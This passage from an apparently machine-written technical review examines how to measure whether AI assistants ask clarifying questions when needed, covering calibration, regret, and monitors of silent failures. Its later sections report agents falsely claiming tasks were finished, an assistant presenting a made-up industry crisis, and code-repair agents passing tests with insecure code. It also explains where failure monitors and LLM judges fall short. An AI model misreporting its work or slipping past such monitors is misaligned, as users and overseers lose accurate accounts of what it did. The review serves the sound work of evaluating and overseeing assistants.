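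No service had an error rate above 8.2% in any language for the requests it handled, so checking those errors would not have revealed the gap. The services had correctly understood many of the requests they passed to a person. Even among requests it got right in both languages, each service handled the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. An assistant with the same weakness would ask fewer questions as more of its users wrote in English, even if it had learned nothing about them.

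Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, set to allow a 5% error rate, but coverage in English was still 17 to 19 points above the average for the other languages. Translating requests into English first nearly closed the gap at the 90% cutoff, but not at the 5% error rate.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The models were right about half as often in the African languages, and their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.82 in English. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average, compared with 50.8% if its confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly. Recalibration, which adjusts confidence scores to match actual accuracy, did not change the share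 of questions a model could answer because it left the answers ranked in the same order.

It isn't clear whether the models were worse at judging their own answers in the African languages or just found the questions harder. Their confidence also ranked answers poorly on difficult English questions, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. When Grimbly selected harder English questions so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, the AUROC gap between the languages nearly disappeared. When he instead compared questions that were equally difficult in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every difficulty level. AUROC can fall when tasks get harder, so it isn't a pure measure of self-knowledge either, and a developer should compare it on the same tasks too.

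A threshold that used to work can also fail when the mix of groups changes. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, chose thresholds meant to keep the error rate on science questions below 10%. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials.

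Their alternative sets a separate threshold for each group, strict enough that all the groups should stay within the limit at once. With an unchanged mix, this reduced violations from 11% of trials to none for Qwen3-4B and from 9% to none for Llama-3.1-8B. But coverage, the share of questions the models answered, fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. An assistant that adopted such thresholds would ask its users many more questions, but not because it had forgotten their preferences.

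### Putting a price on each question

Selective risk counts every error equally and ignores the burden of asking questions. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every level of coverage even though one makes more serious errors. Regret, the difference between the value an assistant achieves and what a reference strategy would have achieved, can account for both the severity of errors and the burden of questions.

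Assistants A, B and C from the first section all ask in about 12% of tasks. Suppose each question adds 1 penalty point and each error adds 4, so a missed question adds a net 3 points. The reference asks every needed question and no others.

| | Unneeded questions per 1,000 tasks | Missed questions per 1,000 tasks | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 60 | 250 |
| Assistant A (learned preferences) | 36 | 20 | 96 |
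| Assistant B (lost sensitivity) | 28 | 210 | 658 |
| Assistant C (raised its threshold) | 5 | 189 | 572 |

Regret separates A from the other two, but it does not show why B and C got worse. It also depends on how heavily errors are weighted relative to questions. If errors were less than 1.5 times as bad as questions, C's regret would be lower than at the start, and its higher threshold would be an improvement.

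In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to whole conversations in a benchmark called RegretBench. The assistant receives an ambiguous request, such as a question about a name that several people share, and a simulated user has one meaning in mind. The assistant earns 1 point for identifying that meaning and loses points for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes and for unhelpful or redundant questions. The reference is a planning program that uses a list of the possible meanings and the details that distinguish them.

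Success rates alone would not have separated GPT-4.1 from Llama 4 Scout, because they identified the right meaning in 79.3% and 79.5% of conversations, respectively. But Llama took 2.1 turns on average, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4.1, and its regret was 0.56, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4.1.

K2-Think V2 had the right meaning in 74.5% of conversations but a regret of 5.2, mostly because it lost 4.6 points per conversation for long outputs. This penalty depends on how much the assistant writes, not how much of the user's time it takes, so a developer would want to set a different penalty for an assistant that thinks at length but asks short questions.

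Regret also depends on how users answer. When the simulated users answered vaguely, Qwen 3.5 Flash took almost twice as many turns and its regret rose from 0.43 to 0.56. Because Ta and colleagues kept only visibly ambiguous requests, RegretBench does not test whether an assistant refrains from asking questions when a request is clear.

### What the comparison requires

To draw a risk–coverage curve, a developer needs a confidence score for every task, and some systems do not provide one. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) omits the curve for one baseline for this reason. Other systems give only coarse scores. In the study by Chatrath and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values across 750 cases, which leaves few levels of coverage to compare.

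The developer also needs to know whether each task succeeded. According to *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), people still have to judge whether an agent completed its task, because automatic checkers mislabel results on live websites. Experts spend minutes on each record.

For tasks where the assistant asked a question, the records usually contain the user's answer but not what the assistant would have done without it. The assistant can record this by writing down its best guess before it asks. Without these guesses, the developer can still compare the two versions at the lower of their two levels of coverage. In the ten-task example, this means comparing the five tasks that the original version handled alone with the five that the later version was most confident about, out of the eight it handled alone. The developer still has to judge whether the assistant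 got each of these tasks right, including those the user never complained about.

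## Whether the assistant's confidence justifies acting alone

Under the cost rule, an assistant asks whenever its chance of being right is below a cutoff. It can go wrong by misjudging that chance or by applying the wrong cutoff. An assistant is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it succeeds in 80% of the tasks where it is 80% confident. Calibration of abstention is the separate question of whether the assistant starts asking at the confidence level that the costs imply.

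### Measuring calibration

Suppose an assistant carries out 100 tasks without asking anything. In 50 of them its confidence is 90%, and it gets 40 right. In the other 50 its confidence is 70%, and it gets 30 right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the tasks:

ECE = ½ × |0.90 − 0.80| + ½ × |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.10.

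The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. A success at 90% confidence adds 0.1² = 0.01, and a failure adds 0.9² = 0.81. The average over the 100 tasks is 0.21.

The table compares this assistant with two others that get the same results. AUROC, from the previous section, measures how well confidence ranks correct results above wrong ones.

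| | Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% and 70% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| After recalibration | 80% and 60% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Same confidence in every task | 70% and 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The last assistant is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which tasks to ask about. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also points out this limitation of calibration. If an error is three times as bad as a question, an assistant should ask when its confidence is below 67%. The overconfident assistant and the one that is always 70% confident then handle all 100 tasks alone. Only the recalibrated assistant asks about the 50 tasks in which it has a 60% chance of being right.

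Recalibration usually means fitting a formula to tasks with known results. The usual formulas don't change the ranking, because a score that was higher than another before recalibration is still higher afterward. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3-14B judged whether its own answers to trivia questions were true. Recalibrating these judgments improved their Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 but left AUROC at 0.779. In Grimbly's study of African languages, recalibration cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 without letting the models safely answer any more questions.

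Accuracy is also a poor guide to calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right, with a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer got 70.5% right but scored almost as well, 0.105, by being less confident about the wrong answers. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence.

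Developers of frontier models rarely publish calibration figures. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026) found no calibration metrics in any of the major model reports that followed GPT-4's, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6. A company that builds an assistant on one of these models will probably have to measure calibration itself.

### Two faults with the same behavior

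Let τ be the right cutoff, and suppose an assistant overestimates its chance of being right, p, by a fixed amount μ. It asks when p + μ < τ, which is the same as

p < τ − μ.

In the first section's example, an assistant that overrated itself by ten points lowered its effective cutoff from 75% to 65%. A perfectly calibrated assistant that treated errors as only 2.9 times as bad as questions would ask in the same tasks. The two would have the same hit rate, false-alarm rate and threshold c. This creates an identification problem, because an observer could not tell from their actions alone whether an assistant misjudges itself or accepts more risk.

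The causes need different remedies. A developer could make the overconfident assistant behave correctly by raising its cutoff to 85%, but if a later update fixed its overconfidence, the assistant would ask too many questions.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss rises with the size of the bias, in either direction. For example, suppose each question loses 1 point, each error loses 4, and the true chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A bias of μ then loses an extra 2μ² points per task. Over a thousand tasks, that is 20 points for a bias of ten percentage points and 80 for a bias of twenty.

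### Supplying the accuracy from outside

To separate the two causes, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the models in their escalation experiment an outside estimate of accuracy. In the loan task, for instance, the prompt might include a decision tree's finding that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 were approved. Because the model did not have to estimate the accuracy itself, the stated accuracy at which it escalated half the time should reflect only its cutoff.

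The researchers then removed the figure, so that the model had to rely on its own estimate. Suppose a model escalates 40% of cases both when the stated accuracy is 85% and when it sees no figure. Without the figure, it is acting as if its accuracy were 85%. If its actual accuracy is 75%, it is overconfident by ten percentage points.

The experiment covered four model families and used records of 119,390 hotel bookings, 20,000 loan applications, 159,686 Wikipedia comments and a million film ratings. Each condition used a sample of 250 cases. The last column of the table shows how much worse an error would have to be than a question for the model's cutoff to be right.

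| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Error cost that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 questions |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 questions |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 questions |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 questions |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 questions |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 questions |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |

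The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, but their average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B. Models' self-estimates were largely unrelated to their cutoffs for acting alone. Mixtral was very overconfident but escalated readily, while GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy in most conditions but acted alone even when its self-estimate was low.

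An average can also hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

The method assumes that a model accepts the stated accuracy in place of its own estimate, which may not be true. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told small open models the probability that their answer was correct. Two of the four model families gave their own judgment about as much weight as the stated figure. For such models, the estimated cutoff still partly reflects the self-confidence that the method is meant to remove. Also, some of the escalation curves in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study went both up and down as accuracy rose, so one escalation rate could correspond to several self-estimates.

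DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the cutoff. They told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, had them reason for longer, or did both. The table shows how often each model chose correctly for a 75% cutoff.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

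With reasoning alone, Qwen's predictions became more accurate, but it escalated less and its choices were no better overall. GPT-5-mini's choices did improve with more reasoning, so the effect depends on the model. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests that longer reasoning could reduce escalation by raising a model's confidence faster than its accuracy. The evidence comes mainly from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

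Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected loss from acting, and comparing it with the loss from escalating. The trained model chose correctly in almost every case, including every case about films, a topic not in its training. But without the stated accuracy, its score on hotels and loans fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. When errors were four times as bad as escalating, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right. The model had learned how to use an accuracy estimate but still could not produce a good one itself.

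### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured a model's confidence separately from how much confidence it needed to answer. They had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answers. They recalibrated these figures using other questions, then asked the same 1,000 again with abstaining allowed. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its earlier confidence was about 77%. A developer could do the same with an assistant by recording its best guess and its confidence before giving it the option to ask.

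The researchers also changed confidence in another model, Gemma 3 27B, by steering its internal activations. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. About 67% of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence in its answers, and 26% from changes in how it turned confidence into a decision. Inflated confidence can therefore remove most of a model's abstentions even if its cutoff for answering hardly moves. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered also fell, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

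### Whether the decision to ask follows the costs

An assistant with the right confidence cutoff for acting alone should ask more when errors are more serious and less when questions burden the user more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models how many points a wrong answer would lose, from 0.1 to 100. The models answered almost every question, however large the penalty. The researchers then used the models' stated confidence to keep only the answers that were worth the risk.

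On a very difficult exam with high penalties, applying the rule raised GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to −0.004. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from −0.78 to −0.46. A model that abstained from every question would have scored zero, and a calibrated model that follows the rule should score at least that on average. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's loss therefore came from ignoring the penalties, whereas more than half of Gemini's came from overconfidence, which the rule could not correct.

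Models can also ask for help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that could either answer a question themselves or consult an expert for a score penalty. At the highest penalty, a correct answer from the expert scored lower than a wrong answer from the model, yet the models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of cases. All seven asked more often when they were less confident, but the size of the penalty had little effect. Four of them asked more often when the researchers introduced a small penalty.

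When the researchers used a separate program to compare the expected scores, results improved by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. A version that used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in each answer did about as well. The improvement therefore came from accounting for the points that could be lost, not from identifying which questions the model was likely to get wrong.

A high rate of abstention doesn't prove that a model adjusts to the stakes either. Moon stated a required level of confidence in the prompt and added a line telling models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At a required level of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising the requirement from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the stricter requirement made the models abstain slightly less. A developer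 who adds a reminder to ask and sees more questions should therefore check that the assistant asks more when the stakes rise.

### Learned abstention and calibrated selection

A developer can train the assistant to decide when to ask, or add a separate component that checks its confidence. Terven and colleagues compared these approaches on 2,000 trivia questions, with the required confidence, τ, set at 65% and at 85%. A correct answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ, and abstaining earned zero, so answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeded τ.

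| Method | Questions answered | Errors among the answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model told the requirement | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning methods | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Recalibrated confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.043 |

The selector was a copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was correct. It answered more questions with fewer errors because its confidence was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.779. The results of reinforcement learning varied too much between training runs to show which reward design worked best. When every attempt at a question is an answer, a stricter requirement also doesn't change what the model learns from that question, because it lowers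 all the rewards by the same amount and the model learns from the differences between them.

Both the filter and the selector scored below zero on a second set of questions. Moon also found that a filter calibrated on one set of trivia questions could do worse on another than abstaining every time. *CATWAY* (2026), a method that lets robots choose between acting, asking and refusing, has a similar weakness. It estimates confidence by having a model answer several times. When the answers nearly always agree, its cutoff depends on how often unanimous answers were wrong in the calibration data, and that rate may differ where the robot works. A filter calibrated on a user's calendar tasks may therefore let through too many mistakes when the user starts delegating purchases.

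### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An assistant asked to "find me a shirt" may be unsure which of many similar products fits the description, or which color the user wants. It should search more carefully in the first case and ask the user in the second. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty. The assistant may even be 95% confident that it has found a good blue shirt when the user wanted a white one.

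Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report two numbers before each step. The first, request uncertainty, was how much the user had left open. The second, action confidence, was how likely the agent's next step was to help, given its understanding of the request. The agent had to ask for clarification whenever request uncertainty reached 0.5. Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which had a detail removed.

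Averaged over the models, the share of correct decisions about whether to ask rose from 58% with one score to 68% with two on the household tasks, and from 32% to 49% on the shopping tasks. The shopping result is still no better than always asking or never asking. The instructions for the two-score version also described missing details at length and told the agent to be meticulous, so some of the improvement may come from the wording rather than the second score. Reporting two scores may also reduce task success, which averaged 28.6% across all the benchmarks with one score and 27.0% with two.

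For an everyday assistant, request uncertainty means a fact is missing, and low action confidence can mean the decision is beyond the assistant's competence. An assistant with neither doubt may still need permission to act, which neither number measures. Developers should check the calibration of each number separately. GPT-5.1's action confidence was too high on every benchmark, with an expected calibration error of 0.24 to 0.66, and correcting it would not show which requests were incomplete.

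### Reading a calibration curve as questions decline

A calibration curve plots how often an assistant is right at each level of confidence. For a calibrated assistant the curve is a diagonal line, and for an overconfident one it lies below the diagonal. If the asking rate falls, a developer can compare the curves from before and after the drop.

| Explanation | What happens to the curve | What else to check |
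|---|---|---|
| Learned preferences | Stays near the diagonal, with more tasks at high confidence | Error rate at equal coverage |
| Lost sensitivity | May stay near the diagonal while confidence bunches around the average | AUROC |
| Raised asking threshold | Stays the same if the assistant accepts more risk, drops if it has become overconfident | Confidence at which it starts asking |
| Easier tasks | May move although the assistant has not changed | Results on the same tasks as before |
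| Wrong or stale preferences | Drops below the diagonal | Results that nobody complained about |

The curve is most useful for an assistant like C, whose measured threshold has risen while its sensitivity has stayed the same. If the curve has dropped, C has become overconfident. If the curve is unchanged but C now acts at 65% confidence when it used to require 75%, C is accepting more risk.

A change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in calibration. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. An assistant could therefore seem to lose its overconfidence because its user has stopped giving it hard tasks.

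Conversation length may also affect calibration, though the evidence is thin. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* describes calibration as worsening over long interactions, and *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model's earlier replies could raise or lower its confidence. Plotting calibration separately for short and long conversations would show whether it changes with length in a particular assistant.

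Detecting a drop in the curve also takes many tasks. With 50 results at one level of confidence, an observed accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points, too wide to distinguish it clearly from 90%. With 400 results, the margin is about ±4 points. Questions supply some of these results, because the user's answer shows whether the assistant's best guess was right. As the assistant asks fewer questions, the developer has to get more of the results from tasks the assistant handled alone.

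If the developer counts every uncorrected action as a success, the curve can look perfect even when the assistant is overconfident. The user from earlier wants an aisle seat 80% of the time and corrects only 30% of wrong bookings. The assistant's confidence settles near 94%, and 94% of its bookings go uncorrected, so the point lies on the diagonal. The assistant is overconfident by 14 percentage points, but the developer would find this out only by checking bookings the user never corrected.

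## Finding errors in tasks where nothing was asked

When an assistant fails to ask a needed question, the task usually still finishes normally. Suppose the user wants a table at their usual restaurant at 8 p.m., but the assistant books it for 7 p.m. without asking what time they want. The restaurant accepts the booking, the user gets a confirmation, and the log shows a completed task with no sign of the error.

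Checking the assistant's claims against the facts may not help either. Advani (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, 2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when the database shows otherwise, such as announcing a refund that never went through. Such claims accounted for 45% of failures in simulated airline service and 48% in retail. A program can catch them by comparing the claim with the database. But the assistant that booked the table for 7 p.m. did book it, so its claim matches the database.

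*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that the right check of the available data could reveal from those that no such check could. If the user's calendar shows a train arriving at 7:15, a check could find the clash with the booking. If no record indicates the arrival time, only the user can find the mistake.

### Complaints and corrections

Users do find many silent failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 of them over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a logging bug put an error page among the assistant's sources, and the assistant sent its user an analysis of a made-up industry crisis. Automated tests and health checks missed most of the incidents. The user found about 70% of them by looking at the output, after delays of 13 hours to 60 days.

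That user had also built the system and probably read its output more carefully than most people would. The list leaves out any failure that nobody has noticed yet, so the 70% is a share of discovered failures only.

To measure what share of errors users catch, researchers have to plant the errors themselves. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each use an assistant to make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Every task had three stated requirements. Half of the participants received a recommendation at once, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement. For example, the recommended lock would take two weeks to arrive, but the user needed it installed within one.

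| | Without clarifying questions | With clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty replies where the user later said they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% |
| Faulty replies where the user named the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |

The differences in reading time and acceptance are statistically significant, while the other two could be due to chance. People who had answered questions seem to have checked the result less, perhaps because they felt the assistant had understood them. They named 23% of the faults on the subjects it had asked about, compared with 37% on the subject it had not, a significant difference. Someone who had just told the assistant they would install the lock themselves was therefore less likely to object that the lock would arrive too late.

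Complaint rates can therefore change along with the asking rate. If the percentages are taken at face value, an assistant that makes 100 errors would receive 30 complaints while it asks questions and 38 after it stops, a rise of about a quarter with no increase in errors. If the assistant also made a fifth fewer errors after it stopped asking, complaints would stay about the same and the improvement would not show in them.

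The study covered single encounters, so it cannot show whether people who have used an assistant for months keep checking it. If they come to trust an assistant that no longer asks, complaints could fall while errors increase. Even the more watchful group failed to name 62% of the faults, although the requirements were on the screen next to the reply. Participants named the fault in only 72% of the replies where they later said they had noticed it. The seat-booking example in earlier sections, where the user corrects 30% of wrong bookings, is consistent with these results.

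### What automatic monitors detect

A monitor can check every task without bothering the user. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built SILENT-Bench, a test set for studying monitors that need no examples of failure. It consists of agents' attempts at simulated airline and retail service tasks, and the final state of the database determines whether each attempt succeeded.

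Their monitor reads the model's internal activations just before each action. It uses only runs known to have succeeded to calculate the average activations and how much they usually vary. It then measures how many standard deviations each step of a new run is from that average, and scores the run by its most unusual step. The developer sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of successful runs, such as 10%, exceed it.

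The table compares this monitor with simpler ones on 660 runs, 64 of them successful. AUROC here measures how well each monitor ranks failed runs above successful ones (0.5 is chance).

| What the monitor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.55 |
| A language model's judgment of the transcript | 0.43 |

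Counting steps alone works almost as well as reading the model's activations. Simple rules can also appear to explain failures. On three of the test sets, a rule that always blames the last step agreed with the labels in 67% to 96% of failures. In most of these failures the agent gave up, and the labels place the error at the step where it did. On failures where replaying the run confirmed which step caused the failure, the rule performed close to chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore argue that a monitor should be judged only by how much it improves on the best simple rule.

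These results may not apply to missed questions, because an agent that gives up stops too early, while an assistant that misses a question goes ahead when it should stop. Replay confirmed a specific harmful action in only 66 of 596 failures. When the researchers excluded every run with a tool error, 73 failures and 62 successes remained, and the activation monitor's AUROC fell to 0.62. Mathematics problems may be a closer comparison, because a silent failure there is a confident wrong answer. The monitor's AUROC on these problems ranged from about 0.63 to 0.81, depending on the model.

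When failures are rare, most alarms will be false. If the alarm is set so that 10% of good runs trigger it, a thousand tasks with 50 failures will produce about 32 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 25% of alarms will be correct. With only 10 failures, there will be about 6 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 6% will be correct. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to choose which runs people should review first.

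Having another language model read the transcript is a common alternative, but Advani also found that it works poorly. None of five judge models exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even when Advani gave them the full task specification. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier trained on the wording of labeled runs reached 0.83 on new tasks, and the tenth of runs it found most suspicious contained 72% of the false claims. (Advani gives a figure of 13% for the best judge, but that comparison is unfair. Nearly half of the judge's test runs contained false claims, so a tenth of the runs could include at most about a fifth of them.)

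*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that repair code, all running on the older model GPT-4o-mini. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the new code passed the functional tests but was insecure, and agents assigned to review the code did not prevent this.

Some monitors have much higher scores. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, reached 98% accuracy with a detector trained on labeled normal and abnormal runs, and 96% with one trained on normal runs only. They counted a run as abnormal if it produced an error, called any agent or tool more than once, or left the path that an expert expected. The detectors relied most on features such as the number of steps and tool calls, which repeated calls increase almost by definition. The abnormal runs that the detectors missed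 tended to be short and to leave the expected path without errors or repetition. A run with a missed question would often look like this, since it is one exchange too short and otherwise normal.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Developers often test a monitor by planting faults, because natural ones are rare and hard to find. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, did this with agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components. Someone reading a log had discovered that one model was giving correct values without opening the datasheet, because a formatting setting had blocked its tools. Ye and Lin then wrote two rules. One flags runs in which the agent never navigated the document, and the other flags runs in which it never used the search or table tools needed for a second check.

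To test the rules, Ye and Lin withheld exactly those tools in 50 runs, and the rules caught all 50. As they point out, this result follows from how they planted the faults. It shows that the rules work as written, but not how many natural failures they would catch. In another test, the agents could use all their tools, but the tools returned either nothing or the wrong datasheet. In 8 of 100 runs the agent answered anyway, and all 8 answers were wrong. Rules that check only which tools an agent used cannot detect such failures.

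*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared planted failures with natural ones. Monitors that detected many planted faults, such as loops and drifting goals, caught only one of three natural cases in which an agent made something up. Their AUROC on natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than chance, though there were few such failures to test on. A simple check of whether the run had ended with an answer caught all seven runs that had stopped silently. Dubey concludes that detecting a wrong but plausible value requires a reference from outside the run. When an assistant fails to ask a question it should have asked, that reference is usually the user.

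Dubey also found that a monitor may stop working when the model changes. A monitor calibrated on one model and applied to another performed at chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised its AUROC to 0.89. An assistant's asking rate can drop suddenly after a model update, so a developer may most need the monitor then, when it is least reliable.

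### Reviewing a random sample

Reviewing only the questions an assistant asked cannot show how many others it should have asked. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that selects some items and leaves out the rest. Someone who checks only the selected items sees the same thing whether none or all of the remaining items are relevant. A developer therefore has to review some tasks in which the assistant asked nothing.

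The developer already knows the asking rate, *r*, from the logs. Reviewing a random sample of the questions gives *p*, the share of questions that were needed. Reviewing a random sample of the other tasks gives *m*, the share of unasked tasks that needed a question. Every task that needed a question is either one where the assistant asked, *rp*, or one where it did not, (1 − *r*)*m*. So the share of tasks needing a question, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are

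π = *rp* + (1 − *r*)*m*

H = *rp* ÷ π

F = *r*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − π).

Assistant B from the first section asks 118 questions in a thousand tasks. Suppose reviewers find that 76% of those questions, or 90, were needed, and that 24% of the 882 tasks where B asked nothing, or about 210, also needed a question. Then about 300 tasks needed a question and B asked in 90 of them, so its hit rate is 30%. B asked its other 28 questions in the roughly 700 tasks that needed none, so its false-alarm rate is 4%.

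| | Questions that were needed (*p*) | Unasked tasks that needed a question (*m*) | π | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 77% | 9% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Assistant A (learned preferences) | 69% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Assistant B (lost sensitivity) | 76% | 24% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Assistant C (raised its threshold) | 96% | 21% | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.007 |

A fairly small review can separate A from the other two. If reviewers check 100 tasks from each where nothing was asked, they should find about 2 missed questions for A, 24 for B and 21 for C. With 95% margins of error, and treating *p* as known, the hit rate is between 56% and 97% for A, 23% and 39% for B, and 29% and 48% for C. The ranges for B and C overlap, but reviewing 100 questions from each would distinguish them, because about 24 of B's questions would be unneeded, compared with 4 of C's. The developer can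 then calculate d′ and c from H and F, as before.

Hit rates are hard to measure precisely when misses are rare. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software bugs, filtered a large collection of bug reports and confirmed 264 relevant ones among those it kept. Two people then reviewed 600 of the discarded reports and found 4 relevant ones. This suggests that the filter missed about 45 in total, but the 95% interval runs from 14 to 111, so its hit rate could be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

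If *n* reviews find no missed question at all, the true share *m* could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

with 95% confidence. A hundred clean reviews show that at most about 3% of unasked tasks needed a question, and three hundred lower the limit to 1%.

A low limit on misses doesn't guarantee a good hit rate, and the more an assistant has learned, the more reviews it takes to show that it still asks when it should. Suppose an assistant has learned so much that it asks a needed question in only 1% of tasks. After 100 reviews that find no misses, it could still be missing needed questions in another 3% of tasks, so its hit rate could be as low as 25%. After 300 such reviews, the hit rate could still be as low as 50%, and it would take about 2,700 to show that it is at least 90%.

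The 3 ÷ *n* rule also assumes that the reviewed tasks are independent. Ye and Lin's two rules raised no false alarms in 207 ordinary runs, which would limit the false-alarm rate to 1.4% if the runs were independent. Because the runs were repeated attempts by three models at the same 25 lookups, Ye and Lin calculate a limit of 4% if each combination of model and lookup counts once, and about 11% if each lookup counts once. Similarly, 200 aisle-seat bookings for one user are little better than a single test, so a sample should include many users and many kinds of task.

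A developer can use reviewers' findings to repair the assistant, but cannot use the same sample to show that the repair worked. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample, because a developer can fix the particular misses that reviewers found and leave similar ones in place.

### Reviewing risky tasks more often

A simple random sample consists mostly of tasks where a mistake would hardly matter. Reviewing risky tasks more often makes better use of reviewers' time, but the developer then has to weight the results. Each reviewed task counts as 1 ÷ (its chance of review). In this example, the assistant handled 880 tasks without asking anything:

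| | Tasks | Reviewed | Missed questions found | Weight | Estimated missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and deletions | 80 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
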